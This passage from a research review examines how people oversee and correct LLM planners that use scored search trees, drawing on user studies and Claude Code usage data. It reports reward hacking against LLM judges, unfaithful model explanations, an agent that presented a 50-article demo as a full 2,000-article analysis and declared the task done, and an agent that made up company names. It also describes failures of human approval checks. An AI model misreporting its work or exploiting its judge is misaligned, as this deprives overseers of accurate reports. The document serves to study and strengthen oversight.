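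To catch this, the user needs evidence other than the description, such as the code, a record of what the code did, or a test result. Liang and colleagues warn that EvoMaestro's generated explanations can be plausible but wrong, and that experts may miss such errors outside their own field.

The harm from a misleading description depends on where the score comes from. In EvoMaestro, a wrong summary can mislead the user but doesn't change the measured score. VIDEE's judges rely only on text, so a misleading description can mislead them too.

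In Lee and colleagues' early experiment with a coding agent, the agent wrote a demonstration script while a long analysis was running. The script processed only 50 of the 2,000 articles, but the agent later presented the output as the full analysis and declared the task complete. As with the truncated articles in the same experiment, a count would have revealed the error, but another generated summary might have repeated it.

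Generated explanations of the search itself have a similar weakness. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* tested its explanations on 21 questions about a small game in which a player crosses a slippery grid. The researchers checked whether each answer mentioned the key facts, such as which move the search had chosen and how risky it was. Only 15 of the 21 answers passed all the checks. One sample answer compared the chosen move with two alternatives and didn't explain why it left out the rest. A user couldn't tell whether the search had rejected the other moves or barely explored them.

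### Plans that exploit the judge

A judge overrates some plans and underrates others. A search looks for the highest score, so it tends to find the overrated ones. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes it as a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

A simplified example shows why more search can make the result worse. Suppose the judge scores ordinary plans correctly, and their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 0.90. One plan in 100 exploits a weakness in the judge and scores 0.95, although its real quality is 0.20. The search returns the highest-scoring plan among those it compares.

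| Plans compared | Chance that an exploit wins | Average real quality of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.72 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.76 |
| 40 | 33% | 0.65 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.45 |
| 300 | 95% | 0.23 |

At first, comparing more plans helps because the search has more good ones to choose from. That benefit soon levels off, while the chance of finding an exploit keeps growing. With 100 plans, the result is on average no better than a single plan picked at random. VIDEE's complete trees average 80 nodes and contain about 40 complete plans, so a small tree gives some protection, but not much if exploits are this common.

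The example treats the plans as independent, but a tree search returns to high-scoring branches, so once it finds an exploit, it is likely to produce similar plans.

Correcting plans one at a time doesn't fix the weakness in the judge. If the search has compared 300 plans and the user deletes a top-ranked plan that exploits this weakness, there is an 84% chance that another exploit takes its place. If the search continues, new exploits will also score 0.95.

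Experiments with imperfect verifiers show a similar pattern. Yu and colleagues compared verifier-guided search with generating separate solutions, and counted a problem as solved if any of the final solutions was correct. On school maths problems, search guided by one kind of verifier scored over 20 percentage points higher when each method produced one solution, but about 5 points lower when each produced 32. On harder competition problems, the guided searches scored about 20 to 30 points lower with 32 solutions.

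This way of counting favours separate solutions because nobody has to choose the correct one, but a planner has to return a single plan. However, Yu and colleagues also tested the verifiers' choices directly, giving them up to 256 candidates for the first step of a solution. With more candidates, more problems had at least one valid option, but the verifiers' choices improved only slightly, stayed the same or got worse.

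The selection rule can make errors worse. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) tested a Monte Carlo tree search of the kind used in AlphaZero. Accuracy on school maths problems rose from 56.0% with a small search budget to 56.7% with a medium one, then fell to 53.6% with a large one. In the trees behind wrong answers, the search had spent most of its visits on a few branches and neglected the others.

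They made smaller changes elsewhere in the search and replaced the rule at the root with sequential halving, which shares the budget equally among the options, drops the worse half and repeats. With eight options and 24 visits, each option gets one visit in the first round, the best four then get two more each, and the best two get another four each. With the new method, accuracy rose with every increase in budget, from 55.1% to 57.9% and then 58.4%. The scoring model was the same, so the scores alone didn't cause the original decline.

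A user can therefore reduce the problem without knowing what the judge gets wrong, by making sure that several branches are explored enough to be compared fairly. Picking nodes by hand can do this, but it needs care in systems like the one Ugadiarov and colleagues started from, which favours the most visited branch in its final choice. If the program counts manual picks as visits, each pick makes the system more likely to choose that branch, even when the new steps score badly.

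Weak judges matter most where there is no reliable check on the final result. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues report that tree search often improves results by 10% to 40% on mathematics and programming tasks with good checks. On open-ended tasks without a check, tree search usually adds little. When scores are only weakly related to correctness, more search can lower accuracy.

Garikaparthi and colleagues saw signs of this in research proposals. Language models gave simple ideas impressive names, such as "Prompt Learning and Optimization Nexus" for a library of prompts, or proposed using graphs without explaining why. Repeatedly asking a model to be more original raised the judge's ratings without improving the ideas.

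The IRIS paper says that letting users reject parts of the automatic review reduces reward hacking. But the LLM judge that measured the improvement could have the same weaknesses as the one that guided the search.

Using several judges is another partial remedy. VIDEE averages ratings from three models. If a plan exploits a weakness in one model to get 0.95 but gets 0.20 from the other two, the average is 0.45 and the exploit fails. If all three models have the same weakness, the average is still 0.95. *From Curiosity to Caution* cites earlier experiments in which combining several scoring models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it.

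A more thorough solution is to change how the program chooses. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) studies the method of generating several answers and returning the one with the highest score. It proves that a modified version eliminates reward hacking when success is measured by how often the chosen answer wins a direct comparison. The proof doesn't cover tree search, but it shows that a better selection method can help without anyone having to find each bad answer.

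A VIDEE user who notices a pattern in the overrated plans can rewrite the criterion. A user who only suspects a problem can stop the search earlier or run the best few plans on a small sample of the data before choosing one.

### Reasoning outside the tree

VIDEE's generator returns a label, a description and an explanation for each step, along with links to the steps it depends on. The tree shows nothing else about how the model arrived at its proposals. For example, if the model considered a summary step but dropped it because the prompt requires as few steps as possible, the user would see only the steps it returned.

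The explanation may not give the real reason for a step. VIDEE's prompt asks for the label first, then the description, then the explanation. A language model writes its output in order, so it has already written the step when it begins to explain it. The explanation may still be accurate, but it could also be a justification that played no part in the choice.

Researchers have tested how well models' stated reasons match what affected their answers. In a common experiment, they add a hint to a question and see whether it changes the answer. If it does, a full account of the reasoning should mention the hint. Models often leave it out, though how often varies widely between models and types of hint. Their stated reasons are therefore useful but incomplete evidence of how they reached an answer.

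The same caution applies to the explanations VIDEE shows for its scores. A user may read that a step scored low because it repeats an earlier one, and write a correction that addresses the repetition. If the judge's rating actually depended on something else, the correction may not change later ratings as the user expects.

None of the controls changes this hidden reasoning directly. A user can delete the step it led to or add the one it left out, but the same reasoning may affect the next expansion. Changing one thing at a time is a better way to investigate. If the generator starts proposing summaries once someone removes the request for few steps from its prompt, that request was probably part of the reason they were missing. Lee and colleagues describe no control for editing this prompt during a search, so at present a developer would have to make the change.

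### When the user is wrong

A search follows an override whether or not it is correct. Lee and colleagues describe no check on the scores that users enter. A mistaken explanation can do more harm than a mistaken score, because it can also distort the judges' ratings in other branches.

In an experiment by He and colleagues, people made good plans worse by editing them. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5, and the agent's original plans for three of the six tasks scored a perfect 5. In the groups that could edit plans, the average ratings for these tasks fell to between 4.3 and 4.8. For one of them, setting an alarm, the agent succeeded 89% to 95% of the time with the original plan and 75% to 82% of the time when people could edit it.

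Editing helped with a currency task. The original plan, rated 2, put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. With editing, the average rating rose to between 2.3 and 2.4, and the success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. Users had a button for splitting a step in two, so most of them either didn't see the problem or didn't manage to fix it.

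People also had trouble telling good plans from bad ones. In each of the three tasks where the plan was flawed, between 79% and 97% of users in the groups that couldn't edit said they trusted it.

Better planners could make this problem worse, because more of the plans that people change will already be good. Suppose users fix 30% of bad plans but spoil 10% of good ones. If half of the plans start out good, editing raises the share of good plans to 60%. If 90% start out good, editing lowers it to 84%. At these rates, editing does more harm than good once more than three quarters of the plans start out good.

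No study found so far measures whether overriding a planner's scores improves the final plan. Participants in the study by He and colleagues edited steps rather than scores. IRIS comes closest, because rejecting part of a review changes the score, but its study didn't include a comparison without steering. The EvoMaestro study didn't measure the quality of the final programs, and Lee and colleagues compared VIDEE's plans with expert plans only when no human steered the planner. The table below therefore shows which errors each control could correct in principle, given how the planners work.

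| Error | What can correct it | What the user has to know | What leaves it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good step has a low score | Picking the step, raising its score or selecting a path through it | Which step is good | Pausing without changing anything |
| The right step is missing | Adding it or describing it to the generator | What is missing | Picking other branches or changing scores |
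| The criterion measures the wrong thing | Rewriting the criterion and rating the tree again | What a good plan needs | Changing a single score |
| The program carries out a sound step wrongly | Changing the task's settings and running it again | What the result should look like | Any control on the search tree |
| The description doesn't match the program | Checking the code or results, then correcting whichever is wrong | What the program actually does | Choosing programs by their descriptions |
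| Plans exploit the judge | A better criterion or test, a different selection method or a shorter search | What the overrated plans have in common, if rewriting the criterion | Deleting or rescoring plans one at a time |
| The deciding reasoning isn't in the tree | No direct control; users can only change the steps it leads to | Something the tree doesn't show | Correcting the stated reason, if it isn't the real one |
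| The user's override is wrong | Undoing it, along with any explanation given to the judges | That it was a mistake | Searching further with the override fixed in place |

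## Whether people use the controls they are given

Each of these corrections depends on a person deciding to make it. VIDEE's user study is the most direct evidence of whether people make them in a scored search tree.

### Six people with a scored tree

Lee and colleagues recruited six graduate students in language processing or data science. Two had no experience with text analysis, two had some, and two had used it in research. Sessions averaged about an hour and 45 minutes. After a 30-minute introduction, participants spent 30 to 45 minutes on the tasks, thinking aloud as they worked. The researchers then interviewed them.

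Participants had to find the main concepts in 100 abstracts of papers on human-computer interaction, a field none of them knew. They first used the search tree to choose a plan. In the second half, they ran a set of tasks in which the researchers had planted errors.

All six participants finished in time and agreed that VIDEE was more efficient than writing code, though they found it demanding at first. One novice said the tree "allows me to explore more tasks that I would not think of myself". Most preferred to complete one best path before looking at alternatives, which kept them from facing too many options at once.

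Participants liked being able to give feedback on the scores but did not find it necessary. They felt confident in the scores because the judges followed explicit criteria and seemed consistent. They preferred to treat the scores as suggestions rather than keep correcting them.

Lee and colleagues don't report how many scores participants changed, if any. They acknowledge that their sample of six is small and possibly biased. Even if all six participants felt the same way about feedback, up to 46% of similar people could feel differently (95% confidence interval).

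The study also didn't test whether people notice a bad score or a weak plan, because all the planted errors were in the execution stage. It didn't, for example, give a useless step a high importance rating to see whether participants would object. Participants who left the scores alone may have been right, or may have missed mistakes.

Participants also had little chance to check the scores. A complete tree of 80 nodes shows 240 scores, one for each criterion on each node. At ten seconds per score, reading them all would take 40 minutes, about as long as participants had for all their tasks. They didn't know the field either, so they had few grounds to dispute how important a step was.

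### Managers with consultants, or reassured users

Lee and colleagues attribute the result to users seeing themselves as managers and the judges as consultants, whose comments help but don't settle the decision. They conclude that the judges don't have to match human judgement perfectly as long as users have enough autonomy.

This is plausible for the final choice, since a user can select any path in the tree by hand. But the scores also guide which branches the search develops, so a manager who ignores them at the end still chooses among plans they helped to produce. This matters more because participants wanted to finish the "best path" first, and that is normally the path the judges rate highest.

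Another explanation is that the visible criteria and the available override reassured people about judges that nobody had rigorously tested. Participants had seen that the judges were consistent, but consistent judges can still be inaccurate. If three models' ratings each vary randomly and independently by about 0.6 points, their average varies by only about 0.35 points. Averaging makes the scores look steadier, but it doesn't remove any error that all three models share.

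Participants also reported more trust in VIDEE's results than in those of systems such as ChatGPT. One said the step-by-step process "looks more convincing", a reason for trust that doesn't require checking the results. Several EvoMaestro users similarly linked their trust to being able to intervene.

The two explanations lead to different predictions when a judge is wrong. Managers would reject a bad score when they know better, while reassured users would accept bad scores more often with an override than without one. To test this, researchers could plant bad scores in a search tree and give only half the participants the override. VIDEE's study didn't do this, but research on forecasts, social media feeds and risk scores tests parts of the question.

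### Forecasts that people can adjust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how high-school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and earned more for accurate predictions. The researchers told them that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then let them rely on either the model's predictions or their own.

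The first experiment had 288 participants in a university laboratory and the second had 816 online. Some participants had to accept the model's predictions unchanged if they chose it, while others could adjust them within limits:

| If they chose the model, participants could | Chose it in the laboratory | Chose it online |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
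| Adjust each prediction by up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| Adjust each prediction by up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% | Not tested |

The model became much more popular when people were given even a very small amount of control over its predictions. They used this control, but on average they changed the predictions by less than the limit allowed. In the online experiment, people who could adjust predictions by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles moved them by an average of 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles, respectively.

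A third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether people would still use the model after seeing it make mistakes. In the first round, the researchers assigned each person to use the model either with or without adjustments. Participants then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for the second round. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had not. Those who had been able to adjust it also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves.

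This supports the reassurance explanation, because the model was the same for everyone and only the control differed. But people who couldn't adjust the model made no predictions of their own in the first round, so they got no feedback on their own judgement and may have overrated it.

The extra trust was also justified, because the model was better than the participants. The average errors in the second round were as follows:

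| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Own predictions only | 24.5 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Model, unadjusted | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |

People chose these methods themselves, so the groups may differ in other ways. The small gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Adjusting the model made people more willing to use it, but there is no sign that the adjustments themselves made it more accurate.

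This willingness helps only if the model makes smaller errors than people do without it. Suppose a control raises the share of people who follow a model from 47% to 70%, and everyone else makes an average error of 24.5. If the model's error is 18.2, the overall average falls from 21.5 to 20.1. If the model's error is 30, the average rises from 27.1 to 28.4. Dietvorst and colleagues note that people might refuse a much worse model, but their participants knew how accurate the model was. VIDEE's users have no accuracy figure for the judges.

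The effect also occurs with predictions made by people. In another experiment by the same researchers, with 2,014 people, the option to adjust raised the share who chose a model's predictions from 46% to 69% and the share who chose another person's predictions from 21% to 41%.

The task gave participants little chance to improve on the model, because they had only the same nine facts. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments sometimes improve accuracy when forecasters have important information the model lacks, citing a 2009 study by Fildes and others. A VIDEE user who knows that the documents are very long, or what the analysis is for, may have such information. Participants in the VIDEE study, who worked on abstracts from an unfamiliar field, mostly lacked it.

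### Controls that do nothing

In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether a control can reassure people even when it has no real effect. They gave people a slider that was supposed to set how popular the posts in a Twitter feed would be. In one version, the slider only shuffled the posts, but people who used it were still more satisfied than those without a slider, by about one point on a seven-point scale.

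Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, repeated part of this experiment with 762 people, mainly from a representative US panel. Each person browsed a feed for 60 seconds with a working slider, a fake slider, a button that only swapped the first two items, or no control. The researchers estimated that a slider raised satisfaction by only 0.13 points on the same seven-point scale.

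They suggest the difference arose because people in the original experiment saw only ten posts unless they moved the slider, so even the fake one was useful for finding more. In the new experiment, people could keep scrolling.

Only about 30% of the people who had a slider used it. Those who did were slightly more satisfied, whether or not the slider worked. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. People who had a slider but didn't use it were no more satisfied than people without one. In a smaller follow-up with 123 people, those who didn't use their slider felt more in control but were also no more satisfied.

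In the follow-up, participants browsed their own Twitter feeds, and between 60% and 67% of those with a slider used it. Most participants also came from a different recruiting service, so the cause of the higher rate is uncertain. People may use a control more when the result matters to them, in which case VIDEE's participants might have corrected more scores in an analysis of their own data.

Other research on unused controls is mixed. *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content* (Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues, 2026) showed all participants the same posts from a fictional platform and offered half the participants a filter. Those offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform. But those who chose to use it rated the posts as more hostile than did similar people who weren't offered the filter, so offering a control can also make people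 more critical.

*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, some involving choices between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the result they wanted unless the choice improved their chances.

None of these experiments measured trust in a score, so they apply to VIDEE only indirectly. They give weak support to the idea that an override reassures people who never use it. VIDEE's participants attributed their confidence to the explicit criteria and the judges' consistency, which may matter more than the override. People can also trust a faulty plan they have no control over, as most participants did in the experiment by He and colleagues.

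### Staff who overrode a wrong score

People sometimes override a score that is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied an example in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, in the US, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. They hear what the caller says and can look up the family's records, which contain hundreds of pieces of data. To make the records manageable, the county introduced a tool that reduces them to a single risk score. Its guidelines strongly encourage staff to investigate the cases with the highest scores.

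The tool miscalculated some of the inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare services. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, staff could still see the correct information in the records and take it into account. They also used their experience and other information to send some cases for investigation despite low scores.

This is the behavior the manager explanation predicts. The evidence comes from real decisions about children, so staff had a strong reason to look closely. But the errors arose in ordinary use, so the study can't separate the effect of the override from the effects of staff training or access to records.

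The hotline staff also had evidence that did not come from the tool. When VIDEE's users doubt a score, the interface offers them a model-generated explanation. They can also inspect the documents, but they can't see what a step will produce before it runs. A user who relies on the explanation has no independent check on the score.

### How users of coding agents intervene

Much larger datasets exist for coding agents. These agents don't show users a scored search tree, but the data record how often people approve, interrupt or redirect an agent in real work.

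Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default. New users turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops. If each turn in a typical four-turn session is equally likely to be interrupted, at least one interruption would occur in about 19% of sessions for the less experienced group and 31% for the more experienced group.

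Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs attention. But someone who approves each action can refuse it at the prompt and has less need to interrupt, so some of the increase in interruptions may replace those refusals. People who found the agent unhelpful may also have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

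Only some interruptions correct errors. In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. At other times, they interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. This figure excludes any corrections they make in their next message instead.

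People are more involved in deciding what to do than how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to list the meaningful decisions in each of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judge who had made them. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

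This suggests that people want a say in the plan, which a search tree offers. But a user can make a planning decision just by giving an instruction at the start, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how often users correct a plan the agent has proposed.

Knowledge of the task seems to help when a session runs into trouble. In such sessions, users the model rated as experts reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The comparison is partly circular, because one sign of expertise was that users corrected the agent more than it corrected them.

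### Approving a command and approving a plan

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an individual action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. This is the clearest sign that people look at plans more closely than at single steps.

A rejected plan isn't necessarily a bad one, since the user may have had a different preference or remembered a requirement after reading it. But the figure suggests that people don't simply accept whatever an agent proposes. If users of a search tree treat complete plans the same way, many of them will ask for changes, even if they never override a score.

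The 97% approval rate is harder to interpret. If one request in 100 were dangerous and users rejected only those, they would still approve 99%. A high approval rate can therefore mean that users check requests carefully and find few dangerous ones, or that they approve requests without checking.

Anthropic tested this by planting an error, which VIDEE's study did not do for scores. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work on coding tasks. At one point in each session, Anthropic changed the text of an approval request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

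The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most approval requests with an automatic check. Even so, the result shows that giving people a chance to refuse doesn't ensure that they notice when they should.

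Many users also choose not to be asked for approval. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a request for approval. About 62% had at some point switched off the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

VIDEE's step-by-step mode could run into the same problem. A complete tree takes about 40 expansions, so a user who stays in this mode would click "continue" about 40 times. The pauses are less tedious than approval requests in that each one shows new ideas to compare. But if attention declines as it did among the testers, users will look least carefully at the steps added last.

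Intervening also doesn't guarantee that the agent changes course. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding-agent sessions from 707 software projects, divides user pushback into corrections, rejections of the agent's work and reports that the result is broken. In one session, the user repeatedly corrected an agent that was adjusting an animation, but the agent kept changing the wrong setting because it didn't check its assumptions before each edit. The session received a success score of 10 out of 100.

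## Design choices that affect how often and how well people intervene

VIDEE displays more scores than anyone could check while the search is running. Lee and colleagues report that generating a complete tree, which has 240 scores, takes up to 7 minutes. Even at 7 minutes, a new score appears every 1.75 seconds on average. They also report an average of five seconds per expansion, which works out to a new score every 0.83 seconds.

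A user who spends ten seconds on each score could check 42 of them in 7 minutes, or about one in six. The user can pause the search or read the rest afterwards, but a correction made after the search ends cannot redirect it.

Checking only the path the judges rated highest is more realistic. A five-step path has 15 scores, which would take two and a half minutes to check. But a user who did this would never look at a good step that the judges had underrated, so an interface has to help people decide where to look.

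### Stopping only where the user can help

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, an interface that displays a language model's written reasoning as a tree before the model gives its final answer. The branches are topics rather than competing plans and have no scores. Users can add, edit, delete or regenerate nodes, and the model then writes its answer from the edited reasoning.

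An early prototype of Hippo stopped at every node and asked the user to confirm it. People quickly lost patience, so the final version stops only where a language model judges that the user's input would help. If someone asks where to go for spring break, for example, Hippo can stop where the reasoning makes an assumption about their budget and ask about it. The user can answer or skip the question. Similar questions in different branches also annoyed people, so Hippo filters out near-duplicates.

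Pang and colleagues tested the final version of Hippo with 16 people. Each person worked on two everyday dilemmas, such as whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money. They used Hippo for one dilemma and a plain, editable text of the reasoning for the other.

| Average rating out of 7 | Editable text | Hippo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
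| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in their decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two interfaces were equally good. Participants answered nine such questions, so the difference in confidence could easily be due to chance.

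What people did is more informative than their ratings of the interface. All 16 participants answered questions when Hippo stopped, but they rarely edited anything elsewhere. Only four typed in their own experiences or opinions with the plain text, which had no such questions. One participant knew they could edit but said, "I don't know where to start." VIDEE's users may have the same difficulty, because they can change any of 240 scores and the interface doesn't show which ones need attention.

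The study didn't compare the final version with the early prototype, so the evidence for stopping less often comes only from early users' reactions. Hippo's layout also differs from that of the plain text, which may account for some of the higher ratings. Because the dilemmas have no right answer, the study can't show whether people's input corrected any errors.

Selective stopping also depends on the model stopping in the right places. In a follow-up session, a neuroscientist asked Hippo about memory, and Hippo stopped at a mechanism described in its reasoning as "a bit fuzzy". The neuroscientist wasn't confused by the mechanism and didn't want to give input. Another participant said so many requests for confirmation made the model seem "not that good".

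A planner could stop and ask the user when a choice depends on something only the user knows, such as whether documents may leave the company's servers. If each question took 30 seconds, answering at 5 of 40 expansions would take the user two and a half minutes, compared with 20 minutes if the planner asked at all 40.

Fewer stops also give people less practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee an AI system by doing the kind of work the system now does for them. Someone who only answers questions about preferences gets little practice at recognising a bad plan.

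### Written feedback and direct edits

The interface also affects how well users can correct a problem once they have noticed it. He, Kim and colleagues studied this in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) with AMBIPOM, which displays a plan as a graph of subtasks for several specialised agents. Users can edit the graph by hand or ask a language model to split or merge subtasks. They can also write feedback on the whole plan or on a selected part of it.

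Thirteen people from one industrial research laboratory each worked on eight questions, starting from plans that could contain errors. They had all the controls for half the questions and, for the other half, a basic version with only hand edits and whole-plan feedback.

Participants answered 37 of 52 questions correctly (71.2%) with the basic version and 33 of 52 (63.5%) with the full one. This difference is too small to show that the extra controls did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. Participants took just over eight minutes on average with either version, but performed 45 operations with the full one and 30 with the basic one.

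With the basic version, participants felt that hand edits matched their intentions better than written feedback did (6.4 versus 5.6 on a seven-point scale), but hand edits took slightly more mental effort. Most people used written feedback for large changes and then repaired details by hand. One participant compared asking for a new version of the whole plan to "rolling a dice".

He, Kim and colleagues also tested how well a language model follows each kind of written feedback. They damaged correct plans in known ways and gave GPT-4o an instruction for repairing each one. For plans that solve school maths problems, they then ran the repaired plans and checked the answers:

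| Repair needed | Feedback on the whole plan | Feedback on a selected part | Selected part, with the whole plan as context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% | 38% |
| Correct a step's description | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Give a step to a different agent | 86% | 80% | 72% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% |
| Average | 84.0% | 54.5% | 65.7% |

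The percentages leave out the few repairs that the program couldn't fit back into the plan.

Feedback on a selected part worked well when the error was inside a single step, but it usually failed when a step was missing. In the basic form of this targeted feedback, the model saw only the selected part and had to keep its inputs and outputs unchanged. Giving the model the whole plan as context helped with missing steps, but only partly. Letting it change the inputs and outputs lowered the average from 54.5% to 18.7%.

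The best form of feedback therefore depends on the error. If a step is badly described, the user can select it and say what to change. If a step is missing, feedback on the whole plan is more likely to work. Whole-plan feedback could alter steps that the user has already checked, but in the test at least 97% of the other steps stayed the same for every kind of repair. The test instructions identified the steps by number, so vaguer feedback might cause more unwanted changes.

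GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may handle all these repairs better. But newer models also make fewer mistakes, so a user has to read more plans to find one that needs correcting. When He, Kim and colleagues had three models write 200 plans each, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 67 that were faulty or unreadable, GPT-4o-mini 28 and GPT-5-mini 5. A user reviewing GPT-5-mini's plans would read about 40 for each one that needed correcting.

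It is hard to stay attentive when errors are that rare. Participants in the AMBIPOM study checked less carefully as their sessions went on, even though their plans often needed repair. Early on, many recalculated numbers or inspected intermediate results, but later they tended to accept answers that looked plausible. He, Kim and colleagues observed this but didn't measure it, though it fits the fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, automatic warnings about problems that a program can detect, such as a step whose input doesn't match the previous step's output.

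### Before or during execution

The *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment by He and colleagues compared involvement at two stages, planning and execution. The averages across all six tasks were close together:

| What users could do | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| Edit the plan | 47% |
| Check and change each action | 53% |
| Both | 56% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Yet 86% of the people who could edit plans edited at least one, and 92% of those who could change actions changed at least one. They had completed a tutorial on the controls and earned a small bonus for every good plan and correct result. Training and incentives may encourage people to intervene, but frequent intervention doesn't guarantee better results.

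Involvement didn't make people better at judging the results either. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each result and compared their answers with what the agent had done. Excluding tasks where editing had damaged the plan, people in all four groups were right 64% to 66% of the time. People with more experience of automated assistants were slightly worse at this. Involvement also increased the workload and lowered people's confidence.

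He et al. conclude that involving people during execution brings more consistent benefits than involving them in planning. But the benefit was significant for only one task, the trip to Japan, where the errors arose during execution. A safer recommendation is to put checks where a particular agent tends to fail.

Their analysis of failures suggests that such a check should display the details of an action as well as its type. The agent failed 235 times even though it had a top-rated plan. In 49% of these cases it chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, and in another 49% it didn't produce a valid action. An approval request for a payment should therefore show the amount and the account, since "make payment" would look the same with the wrong account.

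He and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, showing the action the agent expects to take beside each step of the plan while the user can still edit it. In their experiment, users couldn't return to the plan once execution had begun, even if the first actions revealed that a step was missing. One participant proposed a cycle of "plan, test, observe, back to planning" instead. The two experts in VIDEE's user study wanted something similar.

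### Redirecting a long-running agent

When an agent works for a long time, approving every action is impractical, and the user needs a way to step in when something looks wrong. *InterDeepResearch* (Pan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web and writes reports. One part of the interface lists the agent's actions in order, another shows which earlier results each action used, and a third displays the full text of those results. The user can stop the agent at any time and give it a new instruction, quoting earlier results if necessary.

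A long task can produce more text than a language model can take in at once, so InterDeepResearch replaces the full text of old search results with short references. It keeps the user's messages and the agent's progress summaries, so an early correction from the user stays in the model's prompt. The agent has to write a summary after a set number of actions, or sooner if it makes significant progress, which lets the user check on it regularly without reading every action.

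Users can also select a statement and have a language model trace it back to its sources. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a recruiter looking for the founders of certain start-ups. After tracing one name, the recruiter sees that the agent is searching haphazardly and tells it to find a complete list of companies first. Later, the agent makes up company names, and the recruiter catches the mistake by checking them against the list. Pan and colleagues wrote this example to demonstrate the system, so it doesn't show how often real users would notice such errors.

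Fifteen frequent users of research agents tried the system and rated it, on average, 4.4 out of 5 for flexible steering and 4.8 for showing what the agent was doing. The study had no comparison system, and Pan and colleagues don't report how often people interrupted the agent or whether interrupting it improved the reports. Some participants found tracing slow. Others wanted to delete or edit earlier information themselves, as VIDEE's users can do with steps in the tree.

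Passi doubts that controls like these are enough, arguing in *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem* (2025) that effective human oversight of agents is not currently feasible. The reasons include that agents are hard to observe, that judging their decisions depends on the context, and that there are gaps between the user's goal, the agent's plan and what the agent does. InterDeepResearch makes an agent easier to observe, but the user still has to know whether a decision suits the goal.

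Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and treat steering as one of three kinds of oversight, along with monitoring an agent as it works and auditing the results afterwards. A control on a search tree helps people steer, and the display helps them monitor the plan. Someone still has to audit the results, because an agent can alter data or delete files while carrying out a plan that looked sound.

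### Plausible designs for a scored tree

Some other designs could help people correct scores in particular, but none of the studies above tested them on a scored search tree.

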